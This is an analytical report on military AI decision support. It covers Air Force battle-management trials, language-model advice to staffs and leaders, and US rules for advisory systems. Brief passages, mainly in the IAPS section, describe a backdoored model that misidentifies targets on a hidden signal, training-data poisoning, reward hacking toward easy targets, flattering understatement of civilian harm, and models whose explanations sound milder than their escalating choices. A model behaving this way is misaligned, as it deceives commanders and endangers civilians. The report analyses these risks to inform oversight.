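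Officials gave inconsistent measures of speed for the second trial. Major General Robert Claude compared ten plans in eight seconds with three in 16 minutes, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted into a 400-fold difference per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came 16 times faster and that the software produced 30 times as many solutions. Three plans in 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, and 30 times that is about 340, but two companies each generated more than 6,000 in an hour. Ohlund's figures may average fast and slow tools, or he and Claude may have counted different things as a plan.

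They also described the quality of the plans differently. Ohlund said the software's error rate was comparable to people's, while Claude said that not all its plans were completely viable. Both could be right if people's plans also had many faults. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The Air Force was partly to blame, since it had not given the software any weather variables in some experiments.

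Ohlund said that one change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. This is an estimate, not the result of a second test. If the estimate is right, a single fault caused about two-thirds of that company's invalid recommendations.

### The best machine and the typical human

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund as saying that in the third trial the best software's plans showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

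The 97% and 48% figures compare the best software with typical human performance. Seven teams supplied software, but the Air Force published only one team's score. The highest of several scores tends to overstate quality, even when all the tools are equally good. If 85% of every tool's plans were valid in the long run and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93% through luck alone. Luck of that size cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the average tool may have scored well below 97%, and the best crew well above 48%.

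Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship that needed protection. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of briefing material, but people were deliberately put under time pressure and often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the 97% score had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand, and the time of under a minute does not include that work.

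The result is still relevant despite the difficulty of the scenario, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. The trial is fairly good evidence that well-prepared software can help inexperienced staff with problems outside their training, but much weaker evidence that software outperforms experienced planners at their usual work.

The 97% also depends on what the judges counted as valid. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse a military mission, points out that such planning has no single right answer, since two different staff briefs can both be sound. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), another planning test, warns that its own quality score may reward plans that experts would reject. A single validity rate also does not show whether a workable plan is wasteful, or more dangerous to civilians than another workable plan.

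Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output. But this trial did not fully test how the software handled weather, the weakness Claude had described in the second trial. Because of limits in the simulation, organisers announced weather effects such as airfield closures manually. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

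### Reviewing 6,000 options

In the second trial, 6,000 options for about 20 problems came to about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 1,800 would be unsound. That figure is hypothetical and only illustrates the burden of review, because Ohlund did not say whether the company with the 70% rate was one of the two that produced so many options.

| Share of options that are valid | Unsound options in 6,000 | Unsound options per problem | Chance that five options picked at random are all sound |
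|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 90 | 17% |
| 90% | 600 | 30 | 59% |
| 97% | 180 | 9 | 86% |

One officer who spent a minute on each option would need 100 hours to check them all. To keep up with the software, the officer would have to check one every 0.6 seconds.

An officer does not need to read every option to find a usable one. If 70% are sound and the officer can recognise a sound plan, they will need to check an average of 1.4 options to find one. At five minutes a check, that takes about seven minutes, less than half the 16 minutes people took to write three plans. The software would still save time, but far less than the eight-second figure suggests. Finding the best plan, rather than the first acceptable one, would take longer.

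All of this depends on the officer noticing the faults. Claude said the errors were subtle, and Breaking Defense adds that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. People scored 48% in the third trial, which raises some doubt about how well they could check a machine's plans, but spotting a flaw in a finished plan may be easier than writing a good plan under pressure.

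Plans that share a fault can be easier or harder to review. If an officer realises that the software has ignored the clouds, they can reject every plan that relies on an infrared weapon. Otherwise, they may be reassured that dozens of plans agree, although all of them contain the same mistake.

### Ranking and filtering

Since nobody can read 300 options in a few minutes, the software also sorts them. In the second trial it ranked weapons for the battle manager to choose from, often with reasons. Ohlund said the ranking reflected the commander's intent, the broad guidance on what an operation should achieve. Commanders express that guidance in words, so someone has to decide how the software will turn it into a ranking.

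Suppose a program gives two plans marks out of ten for speed and aircrew safety. Plan A gets 9 for speed and 4 for safety, and plan B gets 5 for speed and 9 for safety. If speed counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.5 to 6.2. If the two count equally, B wins by 7.0 to 6.5. Choosing between speed and safety is part of a commander's job, but here the weights largely determine that choice before the commander sees the list. The commander can still choose B, but only if it appears on the screen and there is time to consider it.

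Filtering can conceal more than ranking does. With the 300 options for one problem, 210 sound and 90 unsound, a filter that sorts each kind correctly 90% of the time would remove 81 unsound options and leave nine, raising the share of sound options from 70% to 95%. It would also remove 21 sound options. One of those might have put the fewest civilians at risk, and an officer who sees only the remaining 198 would not know it existed. A filter that lacks weather data would also miss the problem with the infrared weapons.

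Officials intend much of this sorting to happen out of sight. Zall told DefenseScoop that the services would work "behind the glass, mostly transparent" to the operator, and would offer a rich set of options to counter human biases. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which the computer makes all the recommendations and ranks them by priority, and the human will "then just make some final decisions". This would meet the usual definition of a human in the loop because a person would still have to approve the action, even though the software had done most of the selection. Talbert argues that existing command doctrine has a gap because it sets out who may decide but assumes that commanders can see their options.

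Software can also widen the range of options planners consider. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the second trial, told DefenseScoop that his mind went automatically to a surveillance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. An older Army trial compared two teams of eight officers, one working by hand and the other with planning software. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports no evidence that the software encouraged a "cookbook approach", and suggests that it could encourage ingenuity by letting planners explore more options. With only one team using each method, the trial could easily have missed an effect in either direction.

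### The trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three functions in a trial called MASH (the "M" stands for "Multi-Decision"). DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation joined tools from different companies. One recommended actions, another ranked weapons for each, and a third added the supporting forces. Ohlund wants such software to consider every possible effect and give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions".

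When the tools are linked, an early error can spoil every later step. If each tool's first choice is sound 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three choices are sound only 73% of the time. An option that the first tool leaves out is lost unless a person or another tool restores it.

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could do five or six with the software. He too was comparing performance before and after a week of practice. Ohlund later said analysis was still under way but early trends were like those of the previous trials.

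The Air Force held another DASH trial in July. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes the task as recommending actions against targets and generating rapid courses of action. Henley's article of the same title reports that researchers found a well-designed combination of people and software could free up operators' mental capacity. It gives no figures for workload or the share of valid plans.

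### Bad plans, changed choices and deception

The published results do not include the number of bad plans that officers accepted. A design used in research on AI-assisted writing could measure it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), all participants saw the same AI-written plan for each task, and the researchers planted subtle errors in some of the plans. The Air Force could likewise show every crew the same software-written plans, have the top-ranked plan use an infrared weapon under cloud, and count the crews that chose it. The operators in MASH had orders to look for limitations in the software, so they may have been more alert to bad plans than a crew using an approved system would be.

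It is also unclear whether the software changed anyone's choice, because the published accounts describe separate runs with and without it, not the three-step test that records a person's first answer before they see the advice. A crew may have found a better plan, reached the same plan sooner, or dropped a good plan for a worse one. Nguyen said that her trust in the system grew during the third trial, but nobody has published a comparison of participants' trust with the quality of the plans they accepted.

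An enemy would also try to mislead the software. If the enemy set up a decoy missile launcher and the sensors reported it as real, all 300 plans for attacking it could be workable, but every one would waste a weapon. Judges who checked the plans only against the sensor data would pass them. A test for this would need an opponent who plants false information, and judges who know the truth and score the choice of target as well as the plan. The July 2026 trial came somewhat closer to those conditions. Its scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the simulation, and Ohlund said the trial focused on game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley does not report how the crews or the software performed in these scenarios.

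## Language models as advisers to staffs and senior leaders

An officer who knows the weather can reject an attack plan that relies on an infrared weapon in cloud, but faults are much harder to find in a paper that recommends a blockade over negotiations. Large language models can now draft such papers in seconds, and more than half of the Pentagon's workforce has used one of these models. Researchers have often tested how models behave when playing national leaders in simulated crises. They have much less evidence on how people decide after getting advice from a model, and most of it comes from outside the military.

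### Advice without a checkable answer

Strategic advice is usually harder to check than the identification of a target. A photograph taken after a strike may show whether a vehicle was a missile launcher, but if a president blockades a port and the crisis ends, nobody can observe what negotiations would have achieved. The full results of the blockade may also take years to appear, and by then many other decisions will have affected them.

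It is hard to learn how good an adviser is from only a few forecasts. Suppose one adviser's forecasts are right 70% of the time and another's are no better than a coin toss. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes nearly 50 forecasts with clear outcomes. A targeting staff can collect that many results in days, but a president may not face 50 major crises in a term.

Advice on strategy can also define the problem. Describing a blockade as a test of resolve leads naturally to military options, while describing it as a trade dispute leads to bargaining. The leader still chooses, but from options that follow from the description. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that leaders will mistake a model's fluent text for careful deliberation and defer to it. They base this partly on the disputed view that models only predict likely text and cannot reason. The risk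 does not depend on that view, because good prose can hide a weak assumption whether a person or a model wrote it.

Human advisers frame problems too. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) assembled data on 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and argue that advisers' attitudes to the use of force shaped their advice and, through it, what states did. A president usually knows which advisers are hawkish, but a language model's leanings are harder to know and can change when its developer releases a new version.

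### Language models in staff work

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial language models, in December 2025. The department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported when ChatGPT and Grok were added alongside Google's Gemini.

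In September James Mazol, the research official who also gave the figures for Maven, repeated the total of 1.7 million users and estimated that half a million people used the tools nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reports that staff had built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The total cannot be smaller than the number of users in one week, so Mazol was probably repeating the August count.

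Much of the work is routine. Michael encouraged staff to draft some of the Pentagon's roughly 1,400 annual reports to Congress with AI, telling them to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can" (TechRadar, *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*). But the official description of the military version of ChatGPT lists planning and policy alongside logistics and administration (Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a special task force has been streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose exercises helped to refine Maven.

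These uses have so far been unclassified, but Mazol said the department would extend the newest models to its secret and top-secret networks. Some planners already had Claude and reportedly also used it for targeting in Iran. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026.

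A senior leader who never opens a chatbot can still receive a model's advice through papers that staff wrote with one. If an officer asks a model to cut a 40-page assessment to one page, and the summary leaves out a dissenting paragraph, everyone further up the chain of command reads a document that sounds more certain than the original. The officer and the leader may not think of the summary as advice.

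Military Strategy Magazine describes a US Army War College trial in which officers from a theatre army, the headquarters that runs Army operations across a region, tested language models on planning. The models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography, or retain material beyond the amount of text they could process at once. Newer models calculate much better, and software can supply maps and stored records, so these faults may not last. They are also easier to detect than a poor strategic judgement, because an officer can check a distance on a map.

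### The war college survey

Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and published the results in January 2026 in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Most of the officers were aged 36 to 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate a series of invented cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature changes the average rating.

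The body of the article does not give the number of respondents, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. For the highest of three levels of precision, the average rating has a confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, an interval that narrow would require about 1,150 ratings across the three levels, or nearly 130 officers rating nine cases each. The number of officers would be higher if each tended to give similar ratings throughout.

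Every case described a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology against a powerful enemy. Nine features varied between cases, and officers rated their trust from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". On the rescaled range from 0 to 1, neighbouring answers are 0.25 apart.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
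| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Fully autonomous instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | Fewest saved | Average trust of 0.58, the lowest for this feature |
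| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | Allies, partners or adversaries | No clear effect |

Only civilian casualties changed average trust by more than one step. Full autonomy lowered it by about a third of a step. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but average trust was almost the same under US regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67). The officers seem to have wanted some oversight but not to have cared much whether it was US or international.

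The survey measured stated trust, and no officer made a decision with a machine's advice. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but a person who says that can still approve a model's recommendation at the end of a long shift. The survey's cases also told officers how many civilians and soldiers the technology would harm or save, whereas a commander who receives advice in a crisis does not yet know its consequences and has to judge it on other grounds. Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers distinguish between good and bad systems when someone describes the difference.

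The survey is also better evidence about trust in battlefield AI than about trust in AI advice on strategy. The article is about decisions at the highest level, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the survey's cases describe military technology on ground, air and space platforms, used for purposes such as strikes and relaying communications. Lushenko expects the same attitudes to apply at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree add cases about deterrence or ending a war.

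### The Carnegie exercise on Taiwan

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on AI advice to leaders. Chivvis and Kavanagh asked experts on technology and the region to discuss the American response to a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They then offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences.

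Before debating the proposals, the experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it had made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an AI adviser could slow a decision, even though officials usually promote such tools for their speed. Fake videos could cause further delay. In the scenario, a fake video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, and public anger might have forced Washington to act before anyone had shown that the video was fake.

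The discussion also covered how AI assistants could shift power within government. An assistant built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere, and the agencies with the most money are likely to build the best systems. The State Department could then lose influence even if no one intended it.

The experts found the crisis harder to interpret when they learned that China might have removed humans from some decisions, because they could not tell whether a move reflected a leader's intention, a machine's design or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite a separate experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate after an accidental killing of Americans if the adversary's weapon used AI than if a human alone operated it.

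The Carnegie exercise was a discussion and had no comparison group working through the same blockade without an assistant. Its best evidence is that the experts questioned the assistant they were offered. However, technology specialists may be unusually curious about an unfamiliar system. Officials who have used the same assistant every day for two years might go straight to its list of options.

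### Models in the role of leaders

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed comparison of language models with national security experts, and is now mainly of historical interest. In the study, 214 experts in 48 teams advised a fictional US president in a confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o separately simulated teams playing the same two-move game. The game had no best answer, so the researchers could compare the experts' choices with the models' but not score them.

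GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but they also favoured holding fire unless fired upon. Describing every member of a simulated team as a pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference to the choices. Lamparth and colleagues described a "farcical harmony" among the simulated team members, who hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to reach an agreement through discussion.

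*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. A staff that tested a model only in exercises without time pressure could therefore misjudge how it would behave in an emergency.

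*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with groups of students in four simulated crises. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The second-round figures are hardly better than chance, since each choice had three to six options and picking at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Low agreement does not mean that the models chose badly, because the students were not necessarily right.

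The models' explanations focused on stability, cooperation and reducing risk, but the actions the models chose became significantly more severe from the first round to the second. A leader who relied on the explanations alone could think the advice was milder than it was.

Users can quite easily reduce escalation in at least one small model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran an earlier wargame with Mistral-7B playing all eight countries. Nearly eliminating the randomness of the model's output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to consider de-escalation cut it by 57%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

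The result supports their point that escalation is not a fixed property of language models. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a lower escalation score might mean wiser advice or a failure to deter an attack. If 50 words can halve the escalation, the person who writes the instructions has great influence over the advice, and the leader may never see those instructions. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between AI players and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

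### People who receive advice

A model's decision to launch a nuclear strike in a game does not show that a president would follow its advice to launch one. An article in War on the Rocks argues that games between models reveal little about nuclear conflicts that humans control. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests models' military choices for legal risk and civilian harm, similarly cautions that its scores compare models with one another and do not predict the casualties that would follow if officers accepted the models' suggestions.

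Researchers have begun to study how conversations with models affect people's decisions, though in civilian settings. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants faced a choice with real rewards that affected other people. Some first discussed it in a live chat with an AI, some did so with another participant, and the rest chose without any discussion. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they chose. This is a reason for caution about Lushenko's survey, because people's opinion of an adviser may not predict whether they act on its advice.

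The effect may be larger when people lack the knowledge to decide alone. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people use a language model to help them spot fraudulent emails or network intrusions. With its help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They relied on the model more when the problem was complex, and how definite it sounded affected their trust. Strategic problems are also complex, and a model can sound just as definite about them when nobody knows the answer.

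Time pressure can also change how people use a model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 chat messages from a live hacking contest. Participants had said they meant to work cooperatively with the assistant, but during the contest many teams handed it whole tasks. A staff with an hour to prepare for a meeting might do the same, although the contestants risked only a lower score.

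The problems in the two cybersecurity studies had correct answers. None of the three experiments randomly assigned military staffs to work on a strategic problem with or without a model's help, which is the comparison most relevant to senior leaders.

### Groupthink and persuasion

A trusted model could worsen groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on one view because its members do not want to disagree. One expert at the Carnegie exercise compared having an AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict either.

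A group can become less accurate this way even if each member's accuracy improves. Suppose five advisers must judge whether an adversary will retaliate, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right 68% of the time. If all five consult the same model and adopt its answer, and the model is right 65% of the time, each adviser's accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but the group's falls from 68% to 65%. The group's accuracy improves only if the model is right more than 68% of the time.

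There is some evidence that language models make people's thinking more alike. According to a 2026 Air Force Research Laboratory paper cited by Washington Technology, widespread use reinforces dominant styles of reasoning and pushes others aside. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write the paper, said this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them notice rare exceptions. This is a plausible danger for intelligence work, but the Washington Technology article describes no test with military staffs.

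A model may persuade a leader by strengthening an opinion the leader already has. Researchers at Princeton found that talking to a popular chatbot, like seeing only confirming evidence, made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. A leader who leans towards a strike and asks a model for the arguments in favour could bring a well-written case to the meeting, where colleagues would take it for independent analysis. Research at Wharton, also summarised by Washington Technology, found that people spent less and less time checking a model's answers and sometimes relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong.

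The chat experiment, by contrast, did not change people's choices. People may resist advice about their values, such as how much to share with a stranger, more than advice about facts they cannot easily check. Strategic advice includes both kinds, so neither result settles how leaders would respond.

### Dependence on one model

If a whole department uses one model, the model's biases affect every office at once. Emil Michael said his core concern about Anthropic was dependence on a single untrustworthy tool, and he raised the possibility that a rogue developer might "poison the model". Anthropic's officials worried instead that people without the right training would use its products for work the company had not tested them for.

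CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* shows how much the choice of model can matter. Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to choose escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger Llama 70B tended to reduce conflict. These models are old, but the difference between the two sizes of Llama is still relevant. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that computing capacity was running short and that the department should match the size of each model to its task. A smaller model that summarises documents as well as a larger one might still give different advice in a crisis.

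GenAI.mil now offers three families of models, so a staff can ask a second model for its opinion. That helps only where the models make different errors. All eight models in the CSIS study recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. An American staff that consulted all eight would have received advice skewed in the same direction, and might have taken the agreement for confirmation.

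The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* recounts a scenario described by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which people in authority come to rely on a model so heavily that they can no longer make decisions without it. This is a forecast of a more distant form of dependence, and the user counts for GenAI.mil are not evidence for or against it.

### Loss of skill

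Officers learn to analyse a problem partly by writing about it. A major who has relied on a model for first drafts for several years may reach a senior headquarters with little practice in noticing missing assumptions. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, has said that people must remain able to criticise what AI shows them, "to be sure you are not fooled". Research on other tasks suggests that people who rely on AI can become worse at doing those tasks themselves.

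Nobody has published a measurement of this among military staffs. A former senior official told Washington Technology that the department may not be monitoring the models' effects on users because it rushed to deploy them. The pace of adoption also made a before-and-after comparison harder. A week after GenAI.mil opened, DefenseScoop reported that people who had never used such tools were being told to use them in their daily work. The department could still ask some of its half a million near-daily users to write one assessment a year without a model, and compare their work with that of officers who rarely use one.

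Officers can save time without losing skill. An officer who spends an hour less on formatting a report to Congress can spend it questioning the evidence for a war plan. Whether that happens depends on what superiors do with the hour, as with the time that Maven saves.

### A model as challenger

An AI assistant can encourage a group to agree, but Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that it could also propose unusual options, argue against the favoured plan, or check that the group had considered every major alternative. This might reduce the influence of the first option presented or the most recent report. Considering more options would take time, but they think the delay could be worthwhile if it led to a better decision. A junior officer could also ask a model a question that would be awkward to put to a general.

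Models do not reliably reason about adversaries unprompted. Solopova and colleagues found little such reasoning in the explanations of all six models they tested, but in Payne's games, models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and would do next. An important difference is that Payne required each model to assess its opponent and forecast the next move before acting. A staff may therefore get a sharper challenge by asking a model to play the enemy than by asking it what to do.

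NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame built on that idea, in which an AI played Russia against a NATO team in an Arctic conflict. Players in such a game must respond to moves they may not have expected, but they can judge for themselves whether a real opponent might make them. They do not have to trust the model or follow its advice. The danger is that they start to treat the model's moves as a forecast of what Russia would do.

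The group also has to take a challenge seriously. A human adviser who disagrees can insist, resign or later testify to Congress. A leader can end a conversation with a model without facing any consequences, so its objections matter only if someone in the room takes them up.

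## Rules and safeguards for advisory systems

The United States normally requires several senior officials to approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, but it does not require this approval for software that recommends targets to an officer. Congress considered changing this in 2026, after the war with Iran had drawn attention to such software. The law of armed conflict already binds everyone who acts on a machine's advice, but it does not specify how a headquarters should keep an officer's check of that advice from becoming a formality. Several working practices might prevent this, though there is little evidence on how well they work with soldiers.

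### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected. Both must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

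That phrase does not require a person to steer the weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. On her reading, a person can satisfy the rule by assessing the area and deciding to deploy the weapon, even if the weapon then operates by itself.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before deployment. The first approval comes from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the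 reason.

Advisory software falls outside these rules because it applies no force. A program that recognises missile launchers needs both approvals if it is built into a drone that fires at whatever the program identifies, but neither if it marks launchers on an analyst's screen, even if the analyst confirms nearly every mark and an artillery unit fires minutes later. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame the lack of scrutiny on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact.

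Advisory systems face some other reviews. The 2026 act ordered a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models, and to finish assessing the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, and Maven easily meets that threshold. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer than 500 users.

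### The defence bills of 2026

A provision drafted in May 2026 for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would close the gap. It would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and related policies to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force. It explicitly includes software for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks.

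The Pentagon would have to sort these systems by risk and set requirements for testing, training, human intervention and record-keeping. It would also need a procedure for reapproving a system after its software or data changed. Until the end of 2032, it would report to Congress twice a year on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

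The draft leaves the content of the rules almost entirely to the Pentagon, which could meet its requirements with either strict or light tests. A neighbouring provision sets a goal of putting new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. A planning staff could therefore have a new model before anyone has tested how officers use it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote more specific requirements in its June draft. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft called for human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which inquiries into accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns do not provide. The Pentagon's operational test office would check the systems,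 but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

It is less clear how far the Senate draft covers software that only advises. A fail-safe that restores manual control makes sense for a drone but not for a ranked list of targets. However, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording might cover a strike based on a machine's recommendation, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition for years. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal said writing the directive into law was necessary but insufficient, because oversight has to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

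The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Negotiators can change or drop any provision, so the May and June drafts show what the committees wanted but don't establish what the law requires.

### The IAPS proposal

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose putting advisory systems under Directive 3000.09. They also propose new research, purchasing standards and training. The last column of the table below gives a difficulty with each measure.

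| Measure | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that used AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force | Stop responsibility from disappearing between people and software | The person may lack the time or evidence to check the advice |
| Have operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle | Catch errors before they pass to the next step | It takes many hours, and "carefully" has no definition |
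| Keep logs and readable records of the software's reasoning | Let investigators reconstruct a decision | A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer |
| Require a legal review of each system as a "means or method of warfare" | Treat influential software more like a weapon | Frequent updates can make a review out of date |
| Fund more testing before the 2027 framework is ready | Examine commercial models already in use | Realistic tests need secret data |
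| Build tools that find and repair tampering, and try out a secure data centre | Resist enemy manipulation | Some hidden faults survive standard tests |
| Test systems on simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure | Find software that departs from its users' intent | The next war may differ from the simulation |
| Set purchasing standards for reliability and monitoring | Make suppliers prove these qualities before a sale | The standards need tests that do not yet exist |
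| Train operators, commanders and technical staff in how the systems fail | Help people recognise bad advice | Training has had mixed results |

The research measures address faults that experiments have found in advanced AI models. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data, or tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests but misidentifies targets when a certain signal appears. Even without enemy interference, a model whose developers reward it for confirmed targets may favour unimportant ones that are easy to confirm. It may also give a low estimate of civilian harm because that is what its users want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say these faults could plausibly affect military systems, but they do not show that this has happened in combat.

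Of these measures, repeated review takes the most time for the people using the software. A staff that spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets at each of three stages needs 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of 20 people. It could manage this before a planned campaign, but not when a launcher is about to move. Ordering people to review may also achieve little by itself, since telling Skitka's participants to verify the computer's instructions made no clear difference to their errors.

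There is somewhat better evidence for naming an accountable person. According to research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias depends on several factors, including how accountability is divided. The students Skitka studied made more errors when they felt the computer had taken over responsibility. But an officer with 20 seconds per target and no access to the evidence can be accountable for a mistake without being able to prevent it.

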